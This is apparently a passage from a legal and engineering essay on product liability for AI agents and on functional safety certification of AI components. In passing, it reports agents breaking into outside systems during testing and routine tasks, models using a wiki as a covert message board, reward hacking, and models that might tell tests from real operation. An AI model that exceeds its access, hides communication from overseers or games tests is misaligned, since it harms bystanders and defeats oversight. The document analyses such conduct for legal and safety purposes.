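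Classifying the chatbot as a product would probably not have helped Liang, because the court also found that he had suffered no actual harm. The ruling shows how one Chinese court thinks about a chatbot's mistakes, and it should not carry much weight in a case about an agent that deletes a company's database. The court's argument about inspection seems to me the weaker of its two reasons. If nobody can check a system's quality in advance, that is a reason to be cautious about relying on the developer's care alone.

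### Asking what product liability is for

Sharkey wants courts to stop asking whether AI is tangible. Under the Restatement (Third), when the definition of a product gives no clear answer, a court can look to the policies behind strict liability, mainly mass production and marketing, difficulty of proof, deterrence, and spreading losses. A court would ask whether these reasons apply to the system in front of it. They mostly do for a general-purpose chatbot. Millions of people use the same model, so one flaw can hurt many of them, and the developer is far better placed than the victims to find the flaw and absorb the cost.

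Sharkey's test, which is based on the purposes of product liability, is better than asking whether software resembles a bottle, but it is too broad on its own. *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* was also mass-produced, and its publisher could have spread the cost of poisonings over every copy, so the book would have been a product if those purposes were all that mattered. Courts that adopt the test will still need a separate rule for speech, and the only serious candidate so far is the line between design and content.

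Policy concerns can also weigh against product liability, as in Hangzhou, where the court worried about innovation. Sharkey answers with a comparison to medicines. Regulators review a drug before sale, but some of its dangers appear only when a much larger and more varied group of people takes it, and lawsuits push the manufacturer to look for those dangers and disclose them. Sharkey argues that regulators do not yet know enough about AI to write good rules, and that product liability can produce the information they need. That is plausible for harms that victims notice, but product liability would reveal less about an intrusion that the victim does not notice, like the one at Services Australia.

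Sharkey also suggests avoiding the "product" label by making the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply pay for it. A Florida court came close to this in *Brookes v. Lyft*. A pedestrian hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the company's app was dangerous because it made drivers look away from the road to answer its messages. The court treated the app as a product, largely because Lyft was in the best position to control the risk.

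### Online models, free models and unreleased models

In Europe, the Directive clearly covers a model that customers reach only through an online interface, because it applies to software however it is supplied. In the United States, a court that insists on a physical object could still refuse to treat such a model as a product. Under Sharkey's test, it hardly matters that customers have no copy on their own machines. If anything, this strengthens the case for liability, since the developer keeps control of the model and can change it at any time.

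Open-weight models are harder to classify because their developers publish the weights, the numbers set in training, and anyone can download and run them for free. The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This probably exempts a university that puts a model in a public repository, but not a company that gives its model away to attract customers to its paid cloud service, because free supply still counts as commercial when it is part of a business. Some developers also forbid certain uses, and their models may not qualify as open source, since the Directive describes open-source software as software that anyone may freely run, change and redistribute.

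Suppose a hobbyist's free model, running on someone else's home computer, breaks into a neighbor's bank account. Nobody has supplied the model commercially, so the neighbor has no claim under the Directive. Sharkey's purposes conflict here. The model may exist in a million identical copies, and the neighbor would struggle to prove what went wrong, which are both reasons for liability, but the hobbyist has no customers among whom to spread the loss. Exempting the hobbyist seems right to me, even though it leaves the neighbor to pursue the person who ran the model, who may have no money.

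The Hugging Face breach happened during OpenAI's own testing, before it had sold the models or distributed them commercially. American product liability applies to businesses that sell products or distribute them commercially, so it seems not to cover the breach, however dangerous the models were. The later sale of GPT-5.6 Sol does not change its status in early July. Hugging Face would have to rely on negligence or another form of liability that does not require a product.

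The European answer is less certain. The Directive gives claims only to individuals, so Hugging Face could not use it, but if the models had also deleted the family photos of someone in Lyon, that person could try to bring a claim. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Putting into service means the first use in the EU, in the course of a commercial activity, of a product that has not been placed on the market before. A company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer. The person in Lyon could argue that OpenAI was using its models for business purposes. OpenAI could answer that testing is not yet use, and that the Directive's examples are lifts, machinery and medical devices, which go into service when they start doing their ordinary work. If the test ran on servers outside the EU, OpenAI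 would have a further defense.

I expect OpenAI would win that argument about a benchmark test. Its case would be weaker if its staff had been relying on an unreleased model for their ordinary work, because the model would then have been in actual use. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was working on a routine question about medical spending, which looks much more like use than testing, although the Directive does not apply in Australia. A developer's liability could then depend on whether it was testing the agent or wanted the answer, and an outsider would have trouble finding out which.

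The cheapest-preventer approach points more clearly to OpenAI, which chose the test, removed the filters and built the environment. But a court that reasoned this way would no longer be relying on the sale of a product. If it required a sale, the most obvious product in the Hugging Face breach would be the other vendor's software, whose flaw let the models escape. Hugging Face would then have a stronger product liability argument against that vendor than against OpenAI, whose models broke in.

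## When an AI product is defective

A victim who persuades a court that an AI system is a product still has to show that it was defective. A defect is easy to show when the seal on an insulin pump cracks, but much harder when an AI agent works well but does something nobody wanted.

The Hugging Face breach is an awkward case for working through the rules because OpenAI was still testing the models. A model already on the market is a simpler case. Suppose a customer asks a commercial AI agent to put together a price guide for used cameras. The agent finds a password online, logs in to a stranger's home server, copies a spreadsheet of prices and deletes a folder of family photos to make room for its own files. The server's owner has never dealt with the customer or the developer, but she can still sue because product liability covers bystanders as well as buyers and users, according to the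 Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1200. Strict Liability* (2023), a standard jury instruction.

### Manufacturing, design and warnings

American law divides defects into three kinds. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reprints the definitions from the Restatement (Third):

- A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a cracked seal in one pump out of a million. The manufacturer is liable even if it took all possible care.
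- A *design defect* is in the plan, so every unit has it. A reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without it.
- A *warning defect* is a lack of reasonable instructions or warnings that would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, again where the product is not reasonably safe without them.

According to *Law Proofing the Future*, only manufacturing defects still bring full strict liability, because a victim who complains about a design or a warning must point to a better design or a missing warning. Victims therefore have good reason to call a defect a manufacturing defect if they can.

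Courts apply that label strictly. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), a Texas driver said his nearly new pickup lurched out of control because the rear axle assembly came apart. Ford said the crash broke the axle. A jury awarded the driver $215,380, but the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not asked the jury whether the truck deviated from Ford's "specifications or planned output". In Texas, proof that a product failed is generally not enough, and the victim has to identify the specific deviation.

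### Two tests for a bad design

In 1970 Ray Barker was filling in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader on a California building site when his load of lumber began to tip. He jumped off, and a falling piece of lumber hit him. His experts said the loader needed outriggers, mechanical arms that steady a machine on uneven ground. The manufacturer's experts said he had used it on ground that was too steep. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), the Supreme Court of California overturned a verdict for the manufacturer and held that a victim can prove a design defect in either of two ways.

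Under the *consumer expectations* test, a design is defective if the product performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Jurors can draw on their own experience and on hindsight, according to Plaintiff Magazine's *Products-liability jury instructions*. The New Jersey Courts give jurors the example of a food slicer whose blade kept running after someone took off the guard to clean it.

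Under the *risk-utility* test, which California calls risk-benefit, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. In California, once the victim shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits were greater. The Restatement (Third) puts a heavier burden on victims, who normally have to propose a reasonable alternative design. About half of the states have eliminated or restricted the consumer expectations test in favor of risk-utility, according to Clune's *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (2024).

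The owner of the server would much prefer the consumer expectations test, because no juror needs an expert to know that a request for camera prices should not end with a stranger's photos gone. But the test weakens as the public gets used to bad behavior. If enough agents make the news for break-ins, a developer can argue that ordinary consumers now expect them. The court in *Barker* rejected a similar argument, refusing to let the public's low opinion of a dangerous product reduce the manufacturer's responsibility. It cited an earlier case about a power mower with an unguarded hole that anyone could see. California therefore keeps a second test, under which a product can be defective even though everyone knows it is dangerous.

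### Pricing a safeguard

Juries rarely see numbers as clean as the following ones, but they show how the risk-utility test works. A developer's agents run 10 million sessions a year and commit one harmful act per million sessions, with an average loss of $200,000. The expected loss in dollars per year is

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 200{,}000 = 2{,}000{,}000,$$

spread over ten victims. A safeguard that stops 80% of the harmful acts is worth $1.6 million a year. If it costs $1 million, leaving it out is a design defect. If it costs $3 million, leaving it out is not a defect, and the ten victims have no design claim on that basis.

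*Operational Agency* (2026) lists content filters, human oversight and limits on an AI agent's ability to create helper agents among the safeguards whose cost should be estimated.

The cost of a safeguard includes the usefulness it takes away. Suppose the $1 million safeguard wrongly stops one in every thousand legitimate sessions, and each of the 10,000 interruptions costs a customer $50. The total cost rises to $1.5 million, and leaving the safeguard out is still a defect, though barely. If each interruption cost $70, leaving it out would no longer be a defect.

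The answer depends just as much on the rate of harm. If agents commit two harmful acts per million sessions instead of one, the safeguard prevents $3.2 million of losses a year, and even the $3 million version becomes worth buying. Only the developer can measure that rate, but OpenAI took months to discover some of its agents' break-ins. A developer that misses half of the incidents could conclude in good faith that the $3 million version isn't worth buying when it is.

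Causation is harder to prove when the missing safeguard is weak. A safeguard that stops 40% of harmful acts would prevent $800,000 in harm a year, so a developer that refuses to spend $500,000 on it has sold a defective product. But each of the ten victims can show only a 40% chance that the safeguard would have helped, and a civil claim requires more than 50%, so on those numbers alone all ten lose. The 80% safeguard meets that threshold. For weaker ones, the victim needs logs showing how the agent got in and whether the safeguard would have blocked that route.

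Some losses remain even when the developer does everything the test requires. With the 80% safeguard in place, two harmful acts a year still occur, and the developer would have to pay for them only under a rule that imposes liability without a defect.

### The safety Europeans may expect

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) has a single test for all products. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test resembles the consumer expectations test, but the expectations are those of the public at large. The server's owner is a member of the public, so it does not matter that she never used the agent.

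A court must consider all the circumstances, and the Directive lists several that are relevant to AI agents. They include reasonably foreseeable use, the effect of other products that connect to the product, cybersecurity requirements, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. The cost of a safeguard is not listed. A court could still consider it, but victims in the $3 million example would probably have a better chance in Europe than in an American state that requires them to show a reasonable alternative design.

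The preamble comes close to addressing goal-directed misbehavior. In it, the European Parliament and Council of the EU state that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable when that behavior causes harm. This is better read as applying whether the product stopped learning before or after sale, because the reason given is that people expect software not to behave hazardously. A developer whose agent's model stopped learning before release could still object that the sentence follows a passage about learning after sale. A preamble only guides interpretation, and no court has yet applied this one.

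American courts mostly judge a product as it was at the time of sale. Under the Directive, a product remains in the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it, and the court can consider the product's safety until that control ends. A model that customers reach only through the developer's servers never leaves the developer's control. The developer also cannot escape liability by proving that the defect appeared after release if the cause was an update or the lack of one needed for safety. But releasing a safer model later does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

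### Evidence, presumptions and defenses in Europe

The server's owner starts with an empty folder and perhaps a record of a strange login, while the evidence about the agent is on the developer's computers. If she presents enough to make her claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate and with trade secrets protected. The court can also require the developer to compile documents for the case and to present technical material in a form that people can understand.

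She must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court will presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The developer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. Lacking legally required logs counts.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. A court could go either way on whether the camera agent malfunctioned. The customer got the price guide, so in one sense the agent worked as intended, but it also deleted strangers' photos, which is not what people buy an agent to do.

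If the court does not find an obvious malfunction, the owner can still rely on a presumption for complex cases. She has to show that proving the claim would be excessively difficult despite disclosure, and that a defect is likely. She does not have to explain how the model works, and the preamble lists machine learning as an example of such complexity. If she establishes a defect and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court also presumes that the defect caused it. The developer can rebut all of these presumptions.

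The most important defense for AI developers is that nobody could have discovered the defect. The developer must prove that the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not just its own, would not have revealed the problem. If the model stays in the developer's control, this covers the whole period of control, so a discovery after release can defeat the defense. The defense should be hard to win when an agent released today gets around its restrictions, because developers have published enough such incidents that any of them would know to test for it. A developer might do better with a strange behavior that appears only in rare circumstances and that no test at the time would have produced. EU countries may keep existing rules that deny this defense if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. They may also add new ones for specific categories of product.

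The developer's liability is not reduced because a third party contributed to the damage, for instance by leaking the owner's password. It can be reduced if the owner was careless, for instance by posting the password herself. No contract can limit her rights. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. This starting point matters when a victim does not know whose agent caused the damage. After ten years, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear, her claim expires even if she never learned these facts.

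### The AI LEAD Act

In the United States, the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) is the most detailed attempt in Congress to apply product liability to AI. It is a bill by Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, and PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* page, a legislative tracker, still listed it as only introduced in late August 2026. It would let victims sue a developer on four grounds:

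1. The developer failed to take reasonable care in the system's design.
2. The developer failed to take reasonable care in its instructions or warnings.
3. The system did not live up to an express warranty, meaning a specific statement or promise that the developer made about it.
4. The system was in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition when the developer sold or distributed it. Here liability is strict.

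A victim who claims that the design was defective must show a reasonable alternative, as under the Restatement (Third), unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A system that violates a safety law counts as defective with respect to the risk the law addresses, but complying with the law does not protect the developer. The court can also infer a defect from the circumstances if the incident is of a kind that "ordinarily" results from a defect.

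Lanphear, a product liability lawyer at Reed Smith, doubts that "ordinarily" means much for a large AI model, because its results depend on its training data, its guardrails, the setting and the prompt. This is a good objection when a chatbot gives a bad answer to a strange question, but it is weaker for the camera agent, because an agent asked to research prices would not ordinarily delete a stranger's photos in nearly any setting or with nearly any prompt.

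Under the bill, deployers face less liability than developers. The customer who ran the camera agent would be liable as a developer only after substantially modifying the system or intentionally misusing it. If the developer is solvent and before the court, the court must release the customer on request. But if the developer is bankrupt or out of the court's reach, the customer can be liable for everything the developer would have owed, though the customer can seek repayment from the developer. The bill counts people who use a system for personal purposes as deployers, so a hobbyist who used a bankrupt startup's agent could owe a stranger compensation for a defect the hobbyist had no way of finding.

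The bill would also apply to lawsuits filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier, so it could cover the incidents of 2026. According to the National Law Review, this may raise a due process problem. Another Senate proposal, the Trump America AI Act, was a discussion draft in March. It would place a duty on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

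### Misbehavior as a departure from specification

In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley defended the bill by comparing AI to a toy car that breaks and injures a child. The comparison fits the camera agent poorly because nothing in the agent broke, so the server's owner has to describe what was wrong with it in some other way.

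She would benefit most from calling it a manufacturing defect, because she would not have to show carelessness or propose a better design. Some developers publish long descriptions of how they want their models to behave, and none of these developers wants an agent to log in to strangers' servers with passwords it finds. She could argue that the agent departed from its intended design, as a pump with a cracked seal does.

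The developer would answer that nothing went wrong in production. Every customer gets the same model, the one that training produced and the company chose to sell. The published description describes how the company hopes the model will behave, and engineers did not build the model from it as a factory builds a pump from a drawing. A comment in the Restatement (Third) also defines a manufacturing defect as a "physical departure" from the intended design.

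The owner can fairly reply that identical copies can all have a manufacturing defect, as when a factory sets an oven too low for a day and produces thousands of equally weak bottles. The Texas court's phrase "planned output" also helps her, since the developer certainly planned a model that stays out of other people's servers. But the same court requires the victim to identify the specific deviation, and she would struggle to find the fault among a model's billions of numbers. Some states are more flexible. New Jersey, for example, lets a victim prove a defect with circumstantial evidence.

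There is also a policy reason to be wary of this argument. If a published description counts as the specification, courts would penalize the openness that outsiders need, because a developer that explains in detail how its models should behave would take on more liability than one that publishes nothing.

The AI LEAD Act would close off this route. It has no separate claim for manufacturing defects, as Lanphear points out, and it replaces the traditional language about manufacturing with language about development, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Its definition of "design" includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so neither the developer nor the victim could argue that what the agent did was a departure from its design. Breach of warranty would be the nearest substitute. The bill does not require the victim to have read the developer's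 promise, so the server's owner might be able to rely on a promise made to customers. The developer would argue that a warranty protects only the people who receive it, and judges used to traditional warranty law may well agree.

### Misbehavior as bad design

A design claim is more promising. The owner would argue that a reasonable developer would have stopped its agent from using passwords the customer had not supplied, or made it ask before deleting anything.

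The strongest objection is that no alternative design was available, because nobody knows how to train a model that never pursues a goal by unwanted means. According to the New Jersey Courts, a manufacturer in that state wins outright if it proves there was no practical way to prevent the harm without substantially impairing the product's function.

This objection depends on a better-trained model being the only alternative. But the customer bought a model together with its permissions, tools and monitoring, and the developer can change these other parts without solving any research problem. For example, a rule that blocks unknown passwords is ordinary software. The alternative also does not have to be perfect, because under the Restatement (Third) it need only have "reduced or avoided" the risk.

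A more troubling objection is that a capable agent blocked by one safeguard may look for a way around it. A safeguard that stops 80% of harmful acts in tests might therefore stop far fewer in use, and the victim has to show that it would have worked in their case. The developer's objection has merit, and the best answer is evidence from tests in realistic conditions, which the developer is in the best position to run.

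The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) would help with that evidence. It is a model state law from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. A court deciding whether a powerful general-purpose model is defective would consider whether a person could really have understood and stopped what the model was doing, and whether the developer had tested the controls for doing so outside the laboratory. A control that nobody could use in practice would not be enough to clear the developer. Developers would have to keep logs, test results and incident reports for at least six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them. The bill would also rule out the defense that a model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design.

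*Acting with AI* (2026) would apply product liability more narrowly, using defect rules for systems that work like bounded tools and analyzing an agent with wide authority to plan more like a person acting for someone else. It would still treat inadequate or selectively kept logs as evidence of a design defect. This rule would be useful in the camera case however the system is classified, because without logs the owner cannot show which safeguard would have saved her photos.

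### Misbehavior as a failure to warn

The owner might find it easiest to prove that the developer did not warn its customers. If the developer's own tests showed agents using passwords they found, and the developer told nobody, she has good evidence that the risk was foreseeable and that customers were not warned.

Although she was not a customer and could not have acted on a warning herself, she can argue that warnings often protect bystanders by changing what users do. A customer who knew the risk might have run the agent without internet access or watched it more closely. But she has to prove that this customer would have done so, and people often click past warnings. Under the AI LEAD Act, the developer also has no duty to warn adult users about "open and obvious" risks, and this risk becomes more obvious as newspapers report more incidents.

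A warning should not be a defense to a claim that an AI agent's design was unsafe. Otherwise, a developer could write "this agent may break into other people's computers" in its terms of use and leave strangers to bear the losses. The Directive blocks this, since its preamble states that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. American courts can reach the same result by treating the design and the warning as separate claims. A missing warning can still strengthen a victim's case.

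### When the victim is a company or the loss is only money

So far the victim has been a server's owner who lost her family photos, and she is close to the ideal claimant under the Directive. The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property other than the product itself, and the destruction or corruption of data. She could recover the cost of restoring her photos, but if she restored them for free from a backup, she probably suffered no material loss.

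If she were a photographer, her claim would fail for any deleted files she used for work, even if she also used them privately. The rule for physical property is different, so the Directive would still cover a laptop she used for both work and family. It does not cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) cites JPMorgan Chase's October warning that customers who give an AI agent their bank login will bear the resulting losses themselves. The Directive would not change that, because those losses are purely financial.

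| What the agent does | Directive | AI LEAD Act, if enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a dose that injures a patient | Covered | Covered |
| Deletes a person's only copies of family photos | Covered | Probably covered, as damage to property |
| Deletes a self-employed photographer's work files | Not covered | Covered, as financial injury |
| Empties a person's bank account | Not covered | Covered, as financial injury |
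| Deletes a company's database | Not covered | Probably no claim for the company |

The last entry is odd given the rest of the AI LEAD Act. The bill's findings mention harm to businesses, its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", and its definition of a "person" includes corporations. But the section that creates the right to sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. A court could conclude that the drafters chose "individual" over "person" on purpose. If so, companies could not sue under the bill, and an attorney general could collect damages only for individuals.

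Existing American product liability law has a similar gap. The Restatement (Third) covers harm to "persons or property", and courts generally leave purely financial losses to contracts and other areas of law. Most of Hugging Face's known loss was the cost of dealing with the intrusion. Even if OpenAI had already been selling the models, a court might well have called that cost a purely financial loss. Damage to files and databases is harder to classify, because courts disagree about whether data counts as property.

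This gap matters because many of the known victims are organizations. Besides Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, from the legal research institute LawAI, lists a German wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a covert message board, three companies that Google's Gemini hacked during testing, and four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems. The one clear harm to individuals on its list is a leak of 53 ChatGPT users' images. The Directive would not cover that leak because it breached privacy but destroyed no data, though EU data protection law might.

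Organizations can still sue for negligence or breach of contract under national law, since the Directive does not affect those claims. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act, a draft bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The Future of Life Institute's model bill does not define the losses that a victim can recover, so each state's existing limits would presumably still apply, and a company that proved an agent was defective could still recover nothing for the weeks its staff spent cleaning up.

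## AI as a component: functional safety certification

Functional safety engineers set limits on failure in advance, whereas courts look for a defect after someone is hurt. The engineers who design an emergency shutdown for a chemical plant, for example, decide how often it may fail and then show that it will not fail more often than that. The discipline's basic standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It is not a law, though regulators and customers often insist on it. Engineers who follow it treat an AI system as one component of a larger machine, and they want the machine to stay safe even when that component does something wrong.

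Suppose an AI system adjusts the heating of a chemical reactor minute by minute to get the most product from each batch. If the reactor gets too hot, it can burst and kill people nearby. A separate shutdown system without AI cuts the heat at 180°C.

### From a hazard to a certificate

The work begins with a *hazard analysis*. Engineers list the ways the reactor could hurt people, including through reasonably foreseeable misuse, and estimate how often each would happen without protection. Say they conclude that the reactor would overheat once every two years and burst each time.

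The company then decides how much of that risk is tolerable. The technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) describes *tolerable risk* as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current state of the art. Suppose the company settles on one burst in 2,000 years. IEC 61508 does not supply that number, so the company weighs safety against cost, much as a jury does later under the risk-utility test.

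The preferred way to reduce a risk is to design it out, perhaps by using a smaller reactor. Guards and protective devices come next, and information for users comes last. Functional safety deals with the protective devices. Each performs a *safety function*, which here is to cut the heat within five seconds when the temperature reaches 180°C. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, separates what a safety function must do from how likely it is to do it. The safety integrity level grades that likelihood. Since the reactor overheats 0.5 times a year and the company tolerates 0.0005 bursts a year, the shutdown may fail in at most one of every 1,000 overheatings.

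The engineers then build the shutdown, install it and test it in place, collecting evidence at each stage. They can present this evidence as a safety case, a documented argument that the system meets every relevant requirement in the conditions where it will run. Someone independent then assesses the work. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's third edition, sets minimum levels of independence for these assessors. IEC leaves certification to separate bodies.

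A safety integrity level applies to a complete safety function, and the draft gives no final level to a part of one. A supplier can show that its temperature sensor is good enough for a level 3 shutdown, but the shutdown's level also depends on the valve, the program and how the parts are connected. Similarly, a certificate for an AI model could support a plant's safety case, but it could not show that the plant was safe.

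### The four levels

The bands depend on how often people need the safety function. Engineers call a function *low demand* if people need it no more than once a year, as with the reactor's shutdown, and *high demand* if they need it more often, as with car brakes. The figures below come from the engineering software company itemis.

| Safety integrity level | Low demand: chance of failing when needed | High demand or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
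|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The reactor's shutdown, at 1 failure in 1,000 demands, is on the boundary between levels 2 and 3. The table stops at level 4 because the IEC considers that level's lower limits the best a single, fairly complex system can currently achieve. A company that needs better protection has to add another, separate system.

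### Worn relays and wrong numbers

A *random hardware failure* happens when a physical part breaks at an unpredictable time, such as when a relay sticks. A manufacturer with records on thousands of relays can still estimate how often they stick. A spare relay helps because two rarely stick on the same day.

A *systematic failure* comes from a mistake in the design, software, manufacturing process or operating procedures. If a programmer types 810 instead of 180, the shutdown will fail every time the reactor overheats. A second copy of the program will fail too, so the only fix is to correct the mistake.

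The bands apply to random hardware failures, as itemis points out. For systematic failures, engineers must follow stricter methods of specification, programming and testing at each higher level. IEC accepts that nobody can generally put a probability on a systematic failure, but a company that meets all the requirements may still claim that its safety function achieves the target. That claim relies on industrial experience with ordinary software, where these methods have worked well.

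Engineers have no comparable experience with large trained models, and almost all the AI failures that worry people are systematic rather than random. Deep neural networks even tolerate random hardware errors fairly well, according to TR 5469. Functional safety's good statistics are for random hardware failures, so they cover the smallest part of the problem.

### Why a trained model fits badly

A reviewer can match each line of the shutdown program to a requirement, but a trained model has no such lines. Engineers choose the training data and a measure of success, and the model's behavior results from training. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical Indian edition of TR 5469, describes the choice of data as replacing the specification. If the training data for the reactor's controller included no blocked cooling pipe,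 no document states what the controller should do about one.

Safety measures are also harder to isolate in a trained model than in ordinary software, where engineers usually add one measure for each hazard and test it separately. If engineers give a model extra training examples on blocked pipes, they cannot be sure how much it learned from them, and the examples may change how it handles a leaking valve.

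The model's behavior can also shift with its inputs. A plant may replace a temperature sensor with a newer type that reads slightly differently, or start running faster than it did when the engineers collected the data. The engineers' tests then no longer cover the conditions the model works in, even though the model itself has not changed. A model that keeps learning after installation is even harder to certify, because it soon differs from the version the engineers tested.

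Not everything in an AI system is so difficult. The software libraries that run a model are ordinary code, and engineers can review them in the ordinary way. For the learned part, the Bureau of Indian Standards edition suggests judging how the developer built the model. Engineers would go back to the hazard analysis and check four things:

1. Every dangerous scenario in the analysis appears in the data.
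2. The test data include all reasonable variations of each scenario.
3. There are enough varied examples of each one.
4. The results stay stable when the inputs change slightly.

This is sensible for a model with a narrow job, such as spotting people near a robot arm. It is much less useful for an agent that can write its own programs, because nobody can list in advance the situations the agent will encounter, let alone collect data on them.

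TR 5469 includes a case close to goal-directed misbehavior, under the heading of reward hacking. A camera system rewarded for detecting people may learn to follow the same people around, which earns a lot of reward while it misses events elsewhere. One suggested remedy is an independent system that checks whether the claimed rewards are genuine. This helps if the engineers have anticipated the shortcut or can recognize it.

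### Thirty million hours

If nobody can verify a model by reading it, the obvious alternative is to run it for a long time and count the failures. For example, a company might want to show that its AI controller causes no more than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, the maximum rate allowed for safety integrity level 3 in continuous use.

Let $\lambda$ be the true failure rate per hour, and assume that it stays constant. The chance of seeing no failure in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below the limit, the company has to test for so long that a controller exactly at the limit would have had only a 5% chance of a clean record:

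$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05, \qquad T = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{10^{-7}} = 30{,}000{,}000 \text{ hours}.$$

Thirty million hours without a failure is about 3,400 years for one reactor, or nearly three and a half years for 1,000 reactors running day and night. A single failure raises the total to about 47 million hours. If the company replaces the model every few months, it will never reach the total, because hours run on one model do not count as evidence for its replacement.

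Most hours of running a reactor are uneventful, so the company can skip them and stage the dangerous moments instead. If a dangerous situation comes up once every 1,000 hours, a rate of one failure in 10 million hours means the controller mishandles one such situation in 10,000. About 30,000 staged situations without a failure would then be enough to support that rate, and engineers can run many of those in simulation. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition similarly recommends making rare but serious events more common in the test data.

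The shortcut depends on knowing which situations are dangerous and simulating them accurately. It also assumes that the controller behaves the same way in a test as in the plant. That is a safe assumption for a simple program, but if a capable model can tell a test from real operation, 30,000 tests without a failure are weak evidence of how it will behave in the plant.

The conventional shutdown is far easier to test. Engineers can read its whole program, and to show that it fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, they need about 3,000 simulated demands without a failure, which a machine could run in a few days.

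### What the standards now cover

TR 5469 covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that conventional safety functions protect, and as a tool for designing safety functions. It also sorts AI by how much influence it has on safety, in levels from A to D:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part of the safety system | A model that decides when to cut the heat |
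| B | Used only to develop the safety system | A model that helps engineers write the shutdown program |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A model that controls the heating, and so affects how often the shutdown has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model that schedules deliveries on a separate network |

The second scale in TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology with existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify, while no adequate methods are known for class III. A large general-purpose model probably belongs in class III, although TR 5469 does not classify such models by name.

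TR 5469 offers no adequate methods for class III AI at levels A to C. At level D, engineers can apply the existing standards to AI of any class, because the AI cannot affect safety. Correctly assigning a system to level D is therefore very important.

Carmakers have gone furthest in dealing with hazards that arise without any fault. ISO 21448 (2022), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers the "safety of the intended functionality". For example, a car may drive into a white truck because its camera mistook the truck for bright sky, even though every part worked as designed. Goal-directed misbehavior also involves no fault, but the standard mainly concerns performance limits, such as poor vision. A more capable model would fix the camera's mistake. It might be no less likely to pursue its objective by unwanted means, however, and would probably be better at doing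 so.

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) followed in December 2024. It covers AI inside road vehicles, including the evidence a company needs to argue that the overall system is safe. It does not replace a regulator's approval of the whole vehicle.

For other industries, ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to turn TR 5469's advice into requirements. Experts in AI and functional safety are writing it together, according to BSI, the British standards body. Progress has been slow. ISO and IEC deleted the original single-document project in May 2024 and are now preparing a series. The project page of DIN, Germany's standards body, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside the existing functional safety standards. The latest dated step for any part seems to be April 11, 2026, when comments closed on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples (ISO/IEC).

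The delay matters because the third edition of IEC 61508 will probably rely on TS 22440. The 2025 draft applies directly to class I software, and to class II only in combination with TS 22440. For class III, it covers only the hardware that runs the software. Voting on the third edition closed on November 13, 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists early 2027 as the expected date. Until then, the 2010 edition applies. If the final text keeps the draft's approach, the new standard could refer companies to a document that does not exist yet.

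### A conventional guard around the AI

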